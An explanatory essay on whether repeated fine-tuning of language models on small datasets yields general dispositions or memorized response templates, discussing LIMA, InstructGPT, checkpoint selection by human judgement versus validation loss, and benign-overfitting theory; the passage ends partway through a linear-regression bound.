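# Does training a language model for many epochs on a very small dataset instill dispositions or memorized templates?

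## The training recipe and the difference between a disposition and a template

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a chosen set of example prompts and responses. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, teach a house style, or change how a model behaves in a particular kind of situation. A few dozen to a few thousand examples can visibly change a model's output, and developers who have only that many often train on them repeatedly, until the model can nearly reproduce them.

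Such a model may have acquired a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way even when wording, format and subject differ from the training data, or a template, which is a form of response tied to surface features of that data, such as its openings, layout, length or phrasing. The two can look identical on prompts that resemble the training set. If a developer wanted an honest model but got one that only writes honest-sounding openings, they would discover this only by testing it on prompts unlike the training data.

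### How fine-tuning works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in the example responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, define the quantity to minimize, the loss, as a sum with one term for each token of the response:

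$$L(\theta) = -\big[\log P_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log P_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and each $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to one token, given the prompt and the preceding part of the response. The sum usually covers only the response, so the model isn't trained to write the prompts.

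A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if the model gave it 0.99. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is 2 when every token has probability 0.5 and 1.01 when every token has probability 0.99. A perplexity of 1.01 is close to recall. If every token of a 300-token response has probability 0.99, random sampling reproduces the whole response word for word about one time in twenty, and always choosing the most likely token reproduces it every time. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the tokens, so it can fall whether the weights encode "admit it when you don't know" or the exact sentences.

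At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, computes the loss, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a little. The learning rate sets the size of the move. An epoch is one full pass through the examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, used 1,000 examples, 15 epochs and batches of 32. Each epoch therefore has 31 full batches and a last one of eight examples, which makes 32 updates, or 480 over the whole run. Each example appears 15 times, for 15,000 presentations in total. The same calculation for *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,000 examples, 5 epochs and batches of 16, gives 63 updates per epoch and 315 in all, matching the number the paper reports.

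One pass over 15,000 different examples would take 469 updates, nearly the same amount of training without repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues call the total number of updates the update budget. Holding it fixed separates the effect of repetition from the effect of training longer. On a very small dataset, many epochs can still mean few updates. With 100 examples and batches of 32, there are only four updates per epoch, so 15 epochs give 60 updates, and reaching 480 would take 120 epochs.

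Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank-64 LoRA trains two 4,096 by 64 matrices, with about 3% as many numbers in total. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared the two methods on nine models, using 5,000 examples and one epoch. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss. The best learning rate was around 0.001 for LoRA and around 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, so an epoch count from a recipe for one method is of little use for the other without its learning rate.

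Loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to reference responses. Training loss is measured on the examples in the training set, and validation loss on examples outside it. Practitioners say that a model is overfitting when its training loss keeps falling but its validation loss starts to rise. The number of epochs before this happens varies widely. O'Neill and colleagues, working with customer data from the company Baseten, saw validation loss rise after about two epochs. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that models could train on their target data for 64 epochs before overfitting. Those models had only 512 to 992 steps of pretraining, so they probably had much more left to learn from the data. Neither number transfers to a new model and dataset.

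### How often published recipes repeat their data

Kopiczko and colleagues collected epoch counts from several well-known recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, describes two epochs over more than two million examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports two to three epochs on a large curated set, in batches of 128. The Llama 3 developers say only "multiple epochs". Among the recipes with small datasets, Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 5 epochs on 1,000 reasoning problems, and *LIMO* (2025), by Ye, Huang and colleagues, used 15 epochs on 817 mathematics problems.

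Two newer documents widen the range. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports two epochs of training on 2.9 million reasoning examples. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concerns models that researchers gave a single odd trait in order to study it. They trained these models for one epoch, in some cases on fewer than a hundred examples, using several methods, not all of them based on the next-token loss.

| Source | Examples | Epochs | Presentations |
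|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo Hybrid*, reasoning model | 2,932,239 | 2 | 5.9 million |
| *Olmo 3* | over 2 million | 2 | over 4 million |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | large curated set | 2–3 | not stated |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,000 | 15 | 15,000 |
| Ye and colleagues | 817 | 15 | 12,255 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| *The Model Organism Lottery*, Gemma models | 80 to 12,288 | 1 | 80 to 12,288 |

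Small datasets mostly get more epochs, presumably because a single epoch would give too few updates, though the one-epoch runs show that there are exceptions. This pattern is weak evidence about what works because, as Kopiczko and colleagues remark, most of these epoch counts appear as details of a recipe, and nobody had varied them to see what changed. Their own experiments went as far as 256 epochs on 200 examples.

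### What would count as a disposition

Philosophers have argued for decades about what it is for a thing to have a disposition, such as the fragility of a glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with the simplest analysis, on which a thing is disposed to do M in condition C exactly when it would do M if C held. Two of the standard counterexamples bear directly on language models. In the first, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck because someone who hates styrofoam, called a "mimicker" of fragility, would hear the blow and tear the dish apart. In the second, a glass is fragile but survives being struck because packing material, called a "masker", protects it.

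A template can mimic a disposition in a similar way, by producing the right behaviour from memorized text. An instruction in the prompt can mask a disposition the model has.

Some philosophers answer such cases by specifying the condition C more precisely, which helps here too. A model that copies a template does have a disposition of a kind, to write a certain opening when the prompt looks a certain way. In the sense used here, it has a template if the look of the prompt triggers the behavior, and a disposition if the trigger is the situation that the examples were meant to illustrate. Since one glass can be more fragile than another, the answer may well be a matter of degree, which for a language model means comparing rates of the behavior over many prompts.

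Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that outputs which satisfy an evaluator cannot show that a system has a durable disposition, because the system may only be complying in a way that looks stable. Zare asks for evidence of stability when inputs, context and incentives change. Zare also sets much stricter requirements for character, including continuity over time and an integrated self-model, but a tendency to admit uncertainty needs none of them.

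Persistence across prompts is at least measurable. *EigenBench* (2025) describes an experiment with five language models, each under five persona prompts (neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate). The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the underlying model for 21%. The model's share is sizeable, given that the prompts were chosen to push the models apart. The experiment involved no fine-tuning on small datasets, so it helps with measuring a disposition but doesn't show where one comes from.

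Template copying also differs from verbatim memorization, in which a model reproduces stretches of training text word for word. Researchers can test for memorization by giving the model a training prompt, perhaps with the first few words of the response, and comparing the continuation with the original. Template copying shows up on new prompts, when the model fits new content into a frame from its training data. Many of the responses that Zhou and colleagues wrote by hand open by acknowledging the question before answering it. A model could pick up that habit without ever repeating a training sentence, so a search for long matching strings would miss it.

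### A ladder of tests

Suppose a developer writes 100 examples of admitting uncertainty. In each, a user asks a short question about an obscure point of history. The reply opens with "I'm not certain about this", gives what little is known, and names a kind of source that could settle the question. The developer trains the model until it nearly reproduces all 100 replies. If training instilled a disposition, the model now tends to admit uncertainty when it lacks the answer, whereas if it instilled a template, the model tends to write that opening when given a short history question.

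Every test needs some questions the model can answer and some it can't, since hedging about well-known facts isn't a sign of honesty. Sampling the original model several times on each question roughly separates the two. Each successive test then differs more from the training data.

1. A new prompt of the same kind. The tester asks about another obscure treaty. Both hypotheses predict an admission, so a pass rules out little beyond pure recall. The easy questions are more useful. Asked when the Second World War ended, a model with the disposition gives the year, and a model with the template says that it isn't certain.

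2. A paraphrase. The tester puts the same question as a long, chatty request, or as a command. The disposition predicts the same rate of admissions as before. The template predicts a drop, unless its trigger is loose enough to cover the new wording.

3. A changed format. The tester asks for the dates of ten minor battles as a table, with no other text. There is now no room for the opening sentence. A model with only the template should fill every cell with a confident date, while the disposition predicts blanks, question marks or a column for doubtful entries.

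4. A changed subject. The questions concern the dose of a rare drug or an option in a little-used piece of software. If the model learned something about lacking an answer, the admissions should continue. If it learned something about history questions, it should go back to whatever it did before fine-tuning.

5. A conflict with another pull. The user insists on one definite answer and says that a hedge is useless. The template predicts either no admission at all or the stock opening followed by an invented date. The disposition predicts that the admission survives, perhaps less often and probably in other words.

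If a model doesn't show the trained behavior when the prompt pushes against it, the result is ambiguous. The pressure may mask a real disposition, just as packing can keep a fragile glass from breaking, and models are also trained to follow instructions. Showing the behavior despite the conflict is much stronger evidence of a disposition, because the surface cues and the user's demand both favor a different response.

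The results of Ye and colleagues are an example of the middle of the ladder, though for a skill and not a character trait. Their 817 training problems were all in mathematics, and none was in Chinese. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 73.4% on questions from China's graduate entrance examination, and from 48.0% to 66.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It rose only from 41.2% to 44.9% on Minerva, which includes undergraduate problems in science and engineering. Recall of the training answers cannot explain the first two gains.

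A template might still explain improvement on new subjects. The training responses were long and full of self-checking, and a model that had learned only to write at length and occasionally say "wait" could do better on almost any hard problem. Ye and colleagues themselves approvingly call their examples "cognitive templates". When a form of response is useful everywhere and has a broad trigger, testing the model on a new subject can't distinguish a disposition from a template. Admitting uncertainty is easier to test because it is sometimes the wrong response, and a model that had learned only the template would also express uncertainty on easy questions.

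The original model has to be given the same series of tests for comparison, since it may already have had the tendency before fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues trained two generations of the Qwen model on the same 817 examples. The newer model scored 57.1% on a 2024 mathematics competition, and the older one scored 10.0%. Because the examples were the same, most of that gap must come from differences between the models before fine-tuning.

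Memorization does not rule out a disposition, because the same weights can store 100 replies and encode a general tendency, and both lower the loss. Kopiczko and colleagues observed models that predicted essentially every training token correctly and still did better on new problems than models trained with less repetition. So the developer's model might recite its training replies on the old prompts, use the stock opening on similar ones, and admit ignorance in new words elsewhere. Suppose it admits uncertainty on 95% of unanswerable history questions and 60% of unanswerable drug questions, while the original model did so on 20% of each. The rise from 20% to 60% on drug questions would be evidence of a general tendency, though the further 35 points on history questions could well come from a template.

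## Choosing checkpoints by human judgement instead of validation loss

Training programs usually save the model's weights at intervals, often once per epoch. Each saved state is called a checkpoint, and the standard rule is to keep the one with the lowest validation loss. On a small dataset, that rule tends to pick a checkpoint from the first or second epoch, but developers who read their models' outputs have often preferred a much later one. The later checkpoint has been trained on every example many more times, so a developer who chooses it accepts more memorization and needs other evidence that the model is still learning something general.

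### The LIMA experiment

The best-known case is LIMA, which Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 epochs on 1,000 examples in 2023. They started from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMa, which had not been trained as an assistant. Four hundred of the examples came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200. They wanted the prompts to vary widely and the responses to share the style of a helpful assistant.

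"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" measured perplexity during training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples outside the training set. Perplexity rose, which normally means that a model is overfitting, but the responses improved. ChatGPT, which graded helpfulness from 1 to 6, gave higher marks to later checkpoints, and models with 7 and 30 billion parameters showed the same trend. The team therefore stopped using perplexity to choose checkpoints and instead picked one by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, after looking at responses to 50 development prompts. The paper describes no scoring rule for this choice.

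They then compared the chosen model with five others on 300 new prompts. Crowd workers saw two responses side by side and marked one as better, or neither. LIMA's response was as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. (These are the April 2023 versions.) The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of Alpaca made by training the same 65-billion-parameter base model on 52,000 examples. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves, they marked 25 as excellent, 19 as passes and 6 as failures.

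For 43 of those 50 prompts, the training set had at least one example in a related format, such as advice or a letter. To test LIMA on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, Zhou and colleagues combined the remaining seven with 13 new ones, including a request for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin. Of the 20 responses, 20% failed, 35% passed and 45% were excellent. They took this as a sign that LIMA generalizes well, while noting that the sample was small. With only 20 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 66% for excellent responses and from 8% to 42% for failures. LIMA could therefore be just as good on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones, or it could fail on them three times as often.

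One of the unfamiliar prompts asked LIMA to order a pizza. The response opens with "Sure, here is a link", gives a placeholder instead of a link, and ends with a statement that LIMA can't place the order without a credit card number and an address. The opening looks like the acknowledging style of the hand-written training examples, while the ending fits the situation. A single response proves little, but this one illustrates how stock phrasing and an appropriate reaction can appear in the same answer.

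The training set also contained 13 prompts with some toxic or malicious content, each with a response that refused at least part of the request and explained why. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80%, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused outright to give a celebrity's address, but did worse when the intent was implicit. One user, tired of a neighbor's barking dog, planned to slip something into the dog's food and wanted a substance that would look natural. LIMA recommended Benadryl and explained the dosage.

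A refusal template would produce this pattern, because the dog question reads like an ordinary request for advice, and so would a real disposition to refuse in a model that fails to notice the harm. Asking LIMA separately whether the plan might hurt the dog would have helped distinguish the two. Zhou and colleagues also report no comparison with a model trained without the 13 refusals, so it's unclear how many of the 24 safe responses are due to those examples.

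### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use in conversation. If alignment mostly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

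Two smaller experiments in the same paper support this. LIMA's training set contained only single exchanges, and in live conversations the model failed in 15 of 42 turns. The team added 30 multi-turn dialogues and trained again from the start. Failures dropped to 1 turn in 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues can hardly have taught the model how to converse, so it must mostly have had the ability already. In the other experiment, the team added six examples with demanding layouts, such as a product page with set headings. The new model could write a marketing plan with five required sections, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

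I don't think the hypothesis shows that fine-tuning instills templates rather than dispositions, although it describes alignment as learning a format. It concerns where capabilities come from, and a tendency to admit uncertainty isn't a capability. Pretraining data includes writing by both careful historians and confident bluffers, and a pretrained model can continue either. Fine-tuning has to determine which the model will resemble, and on which prompts. The phrase "subdistribution of formats" doesn't specify the prompts. In the marketing case, a request for structure seems to have triggered the new behavior regardless of subject. That is a broad trigger to learn from six examples, but the evidence for it is only a handful of test questions.

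Critics have challenged the hypothesis on other grounds. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) argues that LIMA and its successors mainly tested chat, where a model can improve through mostly stylistic changes, and that such tests don't show how fine-tuning affects reasoning or the use of new knowledge. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", so supporters and critics could interpret these terms as they liked. It restates the hypothesis in terms of the length of the program needed to get strong performance from a model, and finds that post-training makes those programs much shorter. On that reading, fine-tuning makes existing abilities much easier to reach, which is compatible with either a narrow or a broad trigger.

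### Other runs in which loss and quality diverged

Before LIMA, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had also kept improving past its minimum validation loss. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that they fine-tuned GPT-3 in the supervised stage for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with demonstration responses. The model began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, but further epochs improved human preference ratings.

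InstructGPT's developers chose the checkpoint that scored highest on a reward model, which is a separate model trained on people's rankings of responses to predict which response a person would prefer. People often cite InstructGPT together with LIMA as a precedent for ignoring the loss, but only its selection criterion was based on human judgement, and the selection itself was automatic. The reward model could score any number of responses, but it was a rather noisy substitute for human judgement. When Ouyang and colleagues tested such models on labelers whose rankings were not used in training, the models predicted the labelers' choices 69.6% of the time. The team also split the data by customer, so no customer in the validation set had contributed to training. InstructGPT's dataset is larger than the ones at issue here, so its result suggests that the divergence between validation loss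 and judged quality is unlikely to be peculiar to training on 1,000 examples.

Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct-SkillMix*, published the scores of every checkpoint from a run of 15 epochs on 4,000 examples, using the model Mistral-7B. A GPT-4-Turbo judge compared each response with a reference response, and the win rate, adjusted for length, is the share of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won. The judge did this on 100 prompts held out from the team's own dataset and on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. Some of the epochs look like this:

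| Epoch | Validation loss | Win rate, 100 held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0% | 28.2% |
| 8 | 1.78 | 44.1% | 30.1% |
| 10 | 2.11 | 39.5% | 28.8% |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| 12 | 2.23 | 42.8% | 28.1% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

Between epoch 2 and epoch 15, perplexity on the held-out responses almost triples, from 3.3 to 9.4, while the AlpacaEval win rate nearly doubles. Kaur and colleagues chose the checkpoint by win rate on the 100 prompts and kept epoch 11, whereas choosing by loss would have kept epoch 2.

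Validation loss also selects too early a checkpoint on tasks with right answers, where success doesn't depend on a judge who might reward style. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each run lasted three, five or seven epochs and used one to four demonstrations by a larger model for each of 1,000 questions. In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the success rate on 3,000 other questions always peaked at epoch 3 or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have given a success rate 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points below the peak, with a median difference of 3.9.

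The gap is sometimes smaller or absent. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports four-epoch runs on three versions of a dataset. Validation loss reached its minimum near step 600 in all three. Accuracy was best at step 600 for one version and at the final step, 1,396, for the other two. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 runs, mostly on small sets of mathematics problems, and found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last one.

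### How loss can rise while answers improve

Consider a model that answers questions with two options and picks the right one 80% of the time. If it always gives its chosen option probability $c$, its average loss is

$$L(c) = -0.8 \ln c - 0.2 \ln (1 - c)$$

The loss is 0.50 at a confidence of 0.8, 0.93 at 0.99, and 1.38 at 0.999. Accuracy stays at 80% because the model picks the same options each time. The wrong answers cause all the increase, since the right ones add less to the loss as confidence grows. At a confidence of 0.999, a right answer adds 0.001 and a wrong one adds 6.9.

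Accuracy can even improve as the loss gets worse. If further training takes the model to 85% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99, its loss rises from 0.50 to 0.70. Repetition tends to make a model more confident, because once it predicts nearly every training token correctly, it can reduce its training loss only by raising its confidence further.

Free text works similarly, except that the "wrong" answers may be good, because the reference response is only one of many acceptable ones. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to one first word for a list of suggestions. If the reference begins with another word, that token alone adds at least 4.6 to the loss, though a reader would be happy with either. LIMA measured perplexity on Stack Exchange answers but judged quality on assistant-style replies, so some of the rise in perplexity may also reflect the model's move away from forum prose.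 I doubt that this explains all of it, since 40% of the training examples came from Stack Exchange.

A rising loss at constant accuracy still measures overconfidence, because the formula has its minimum at $c = 0.8$, where confidence matches accuracy. Overconfidence may not matter much to a developer who wants a model that writes good recipes, but it is worrying for one who wants a model that admits what it doesn't know. This is true even though the probabilities a model assigns to tokens differ from the doubts it expresses in words. A judge who reads one response per prompt can't see the probabilities or how often the model is confidently wrong.

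### Eight epochs on customer data

O'Neill and colleagues published the most systematic study of epoch count in September 2026. They used four datasets from companies' production tasks, each with 5,000 examples, and trained for one, two, four or eight epochs. Each length was a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule. The main models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. After each run, they measured validation loss, an automatic judge's score on the trained task, and accuracy on IFEval, a general test of whether a model follows explicit instructions.

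In every combination of 8B model, method and task, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while the judged task score held or improved through eight epochs. These results match what Zhou and colleagues saw. The new finding is that accuracy on IFEval, the third measurement, fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations. In the worst example, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on customer-support data, it fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Fine-tuning on one task also lowered the scores on the other three, by 0.05 to 0.44 in the longest runs.

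IFEval resembles the changed-format test in the previous section's ladder, so a model that has learned a template should do badly on it. But a model that has only forgotten some of its earlier training should also do badly. To tell the two apart, one would have to go beyond the accuracy score, read the failures, and count how many look like customer-support replies.

Repetition is not the only possible cause of the damage. In a single extra run, the team trained for eight epochs at a constant learning rate instead of letting it decay. Validation loss was almost the same as in the matching run with decay, but IFEval accuracy was 0.15 instead of 0.39. Some of the damage therefore comes from large updates late in training.

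The steady task score may also be misleading, because the evaluator that judged the fine-tuned models also helped create their training data. To build each dataset, a model drafted a response, the evaluator graded it and explained its faults, and the model revised it until it passed. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is therefore not independent of the data, and they use IFEval as a check. A model that had learned only the form of a passing response would also keep a high score through eight epochs.

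In the same study, when the team held the model, dataset and tuning method fixed and varied the learning rate and batch size, lower validation loss went with higher judged quality, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. These runs all lasted one epoch, so none had reached the stage at which loss and quality diverge. The relation also failed to hold between model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks, yet the judges scored them lower. Loss can help a developer choose a learning rate, but it's a poor way to choose a number of epochs or a base model.

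### What fifty prompts can establish

Even if validation loss picks too early a checkpoint, a person with 50 prompts may not pick the right one. Suppose judges compare a checkpoint's responses with those of a fixed baseline, and its true win rate is 50%. With 50 prompts, the standard error of the measured win rate is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 50}$, or 7 percentage points. If the judges independently score six equally good checkpoints, one for each epoch from the fifth to the tenth, the highest score will on average be 1.27 standard errors too high, or about 9 points.

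In practice the inflation is smaller, because the checkpoints answer the same prompts and tend to do well or badly on the same ones. If half of the variance is common to all six, the inflation is about 6 points. Direct comparison between two checkpoints is also noisy, since two equally good ones will produce a split of 30 to 20 or wider about one time in five. The split must be at least 33 to 17 to reach the conventional 5% significance level.

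Kaur and colleagues' figures contain a real example. On their 100 held-out prompts, epoch 11 had a win rate of 52.8%, which was 8.5 points above the 44.3% average for epochs 7 to 15. On AlpacaEval, it scored 29.8%, only 0.1 points above the 29.7% average for the same epochs. Epoch 11 was far better than epoch 2, as the held-out results indicated, but its advantage over its neighbors on those prompts seems to have been luck.

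Chang and colleagues measured the same effect across their 75 runs. They randomly split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it and 0.05 points better on the other. In a further analysis of 60 runs, they chose checkpoints using a separate validation set of a little over 300 math problems. These checkpoints scored 0.71 points higher than those chosen by loss and 0.01 points higher than the last checkpoints, with a confidence interval for the latter difference of −0.33 to 0.35. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* notes that, in its own results, even 3,000 questions are often too few to distinguish neighboring epochs.

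This inflation doesn't affect LIMA's published comparisons, because they used 300 other prompts and crowd workers who took no part in the selection. But the paper doesn't show that the selected checkpoint was better than the ones next to it, or than the one at epoch 15.

Another problem is that the same people wrote the 50 development prompts and the 200 hand-written training prompts. Zhou and colleagues split into two groups, and Group A wrote both of these sets, so the development set favors a checkpoint that answers this group's sort of question in the style the team had decided to teach. Group B wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and the other 70 came from Reddit. The team admits that "significant contact" between the groups beforehand left shared assumptions visible in the data.

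More prompts of the same kind would reduce the noise but would still reveal little about unfamiliar situations. In the sample of 50 test prompts that the LIMA team graded, seven had no related training example. If the development set had a similar mix, a checkpoint that failed half of its unfamiliar prompts would lose only about two more prompts than one that failed a fifth of them. That difference is smaller than the standard error on 50 prompts, which is about three and a half prompts, so a collapse on unfamiliar prompts would not show up in the total.

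### The case for choosing by hand

Even so, the LIMA team's decision was reasonable. They had seen that validation loss was misleading, and reading the responses directly tested what they cared about. In Kaur and colleagues' run, choosing the checkpoint by loss would have given a win rate of 16.5% instead of about 30%. The noise in a 50-prompt comparison is minor compared with a mistake of that size. If epochs 5 to 10 were about equally good, picking among them by luck did no harm.

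Reading responses is also a good way to find faults that nobody thought to measure. A fault that appears in 10% of responses has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 50, and one that appears in 2% has a 64% chance. Some faults, such as ending every answer with the same sentence, are obvious to a reader without a significance test.

*Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the text coding agents have to process. Its developers tested the last five checkpoints on material unlike the training data and released the one from step 2,000, although they acknowledge that the published scores favor step 2,200. The released checkpoint was the only one to pass all four tests on real workloads. The final checkpoint scored best on similarity to the reference texts, but a diagnostic test found an error that the table of scores did not show. The checkpoint had reversed two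 of its compression levels, so it cut more text at the setting where it should have cut less.

Reading responses is a good way to reject a broken checkpoint but a poor way to rank several sound ones. Readers can also spot a memorized template if they see many responses from one model together, but comparing responses in pairs, one prompt at a time, hides the repetition almost completely.

### What a better protocol would measure

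A developer could keep the advantages of human judgement and fix most of these weaknesses with little extra work. The simplest change is to add comparisons. Chang and colleagues recommend comparing the chosen checkpoint with both the last one and the one with the lowest loss, since a selection method can beat a bad rule and still be no better than taking the last checkpoint. A study of dispositions should also include the original model in the comparison.

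The prompts used to choose a checkpoint should be different from those used to report its quality, and should preferably come from different people. Ouyang and colleagues set a good example by splitting their prompts by customer and using a second group of labelers who had written none of the training data. The people reading the responses shouldn't know which checkpoint produced each one. About 400 prompts give a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way on a rate near 50%, and about 1,100 give 3 points. That is too many to read closely, but a person can read 50 and leave the rest to an automatic judge whose grades they have checked against their own.

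The prompts used to choose a checkpoint should also include many unfamiliar ones, scored separately. An ordinary sample contains too few of them, and a combined average hides how the model does on them. The choice of checkpoint can depend on that separate score. Research on over-memorization has found that choosing by perplexity can lead to a different balance between familiar and unfamiliar problems than choosing by accuracy. Some researchers also stop training early to limit emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. Validation loss is still worth recording because it can warn of overconfidence.

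For a particular trait, the developer needs to measure how often the behavior appears where it is appropriate and where it isn't. Take the earlier example of 100 replies that admit uncertainty about obscure history. Suppose the checkpoint from epoch 3 admits uncertainty on 70% of unanswerable history questions, 55% of unanswerable questions about drugs and 5% of easy questions, while the one from epoch 15 does so on 95%, 57% and 40%. Someone who reads 50 responses to obscure history questions from each checkpoint will prefer epoch 15, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Testing 400 questions of each kind would show that the extra 12 epochs added 25 points on prompts that resemble the training data and 35 points of needless hedging on easy questions. The 2-point gain on drug questions is within the margin of error, so the extra training strengthened the template but left the disposition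 about where it was at epoch 3.

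## What the theory of interpolation and benign overfitting predicts

A developer who keeps a late checkpoint accepts a model that nearly reproduces its training examples. Statisticians say a model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including the noise. Statistics textbooks traditionally treat such a close fit as a mistake, because a model that has fitted the noise should predict new data badly. Since 2016, theorists have worked out when interpolation hurts predictions and when it doesn't. Their results concern models much simpler than a language model, but they lead to a fairly definite prediction about templates.

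### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The labels then had no relation to the images, yet a network with 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. It scored 9.8% on test images, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels without the usual safeguards against overfitting, the same network also reached 100% on the training images but scored 85.8% on the test images.

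A perfect fit alone therefore can't show how well a model will predict. The experiment also ruled out the standard explanation of why networks predict well. Classical theory guarantees good prediction when a family of models is too simple to fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that such a family would have had a high training error on the random labels, while these networks had almost none.

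When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose gradually with the share of wrong labels. The networks had memorized the noise while also learning the remaining pattern. Fine-tuning poses a similar problem. Many settings of the weights reproduce the same 100 replies but produce different replies to other prompts, so the model's behavior on those prompts depends on which setting training reaches.

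### When fitting the noise is harmless

Linear regression is the simplest model in which to study this. The prediction for an input $x$ is $x^\top\theta$, where $\theta$ is a list of weights, and each target equals $x^\top\theta^*$ plus noise, where $\theta^*$ is the best possible list. With more weights than examples, infinitely many choices of $\theta$ fit the data exactly. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, analyzed the shortest one, the minimum-norm interpolator:

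$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

The rows of $X$ are the $n$ training inputs and $y$ lists their targets. The excess risk is the amount by which $\hat\theta$ predicts worse than $\theta^*$ on new data from the same source:

$$R(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - x^\top\hat\theta)^2 - (y - x^\top\theta^*)^2\big]$$

Its size depends on how the inputs vary. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along successive directions, largest first (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix $\Sigma$). Two "effective ranks" describe the directions that remain after the $k$ strongest:

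$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

If $p$ directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal $p$. If one direction dwarfs the others, both are close to 1. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. It separates a few strong directions from a long tail of weak ones. Provided that $k^*$ is less than a certain fraction of $n$, the following bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

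$$R(\hat\theta) \le c\,(B + V)$$

$$B = \lambda_1\|\theta^*\|^2 \max\big\{\sqrt{r_0/n},\ r_0/n,\ \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}\big\}, \qquad V = \sigma_y^2 \ln(1/\delta)\,\big(k^*/n + n/R_{k^*}\big)$$

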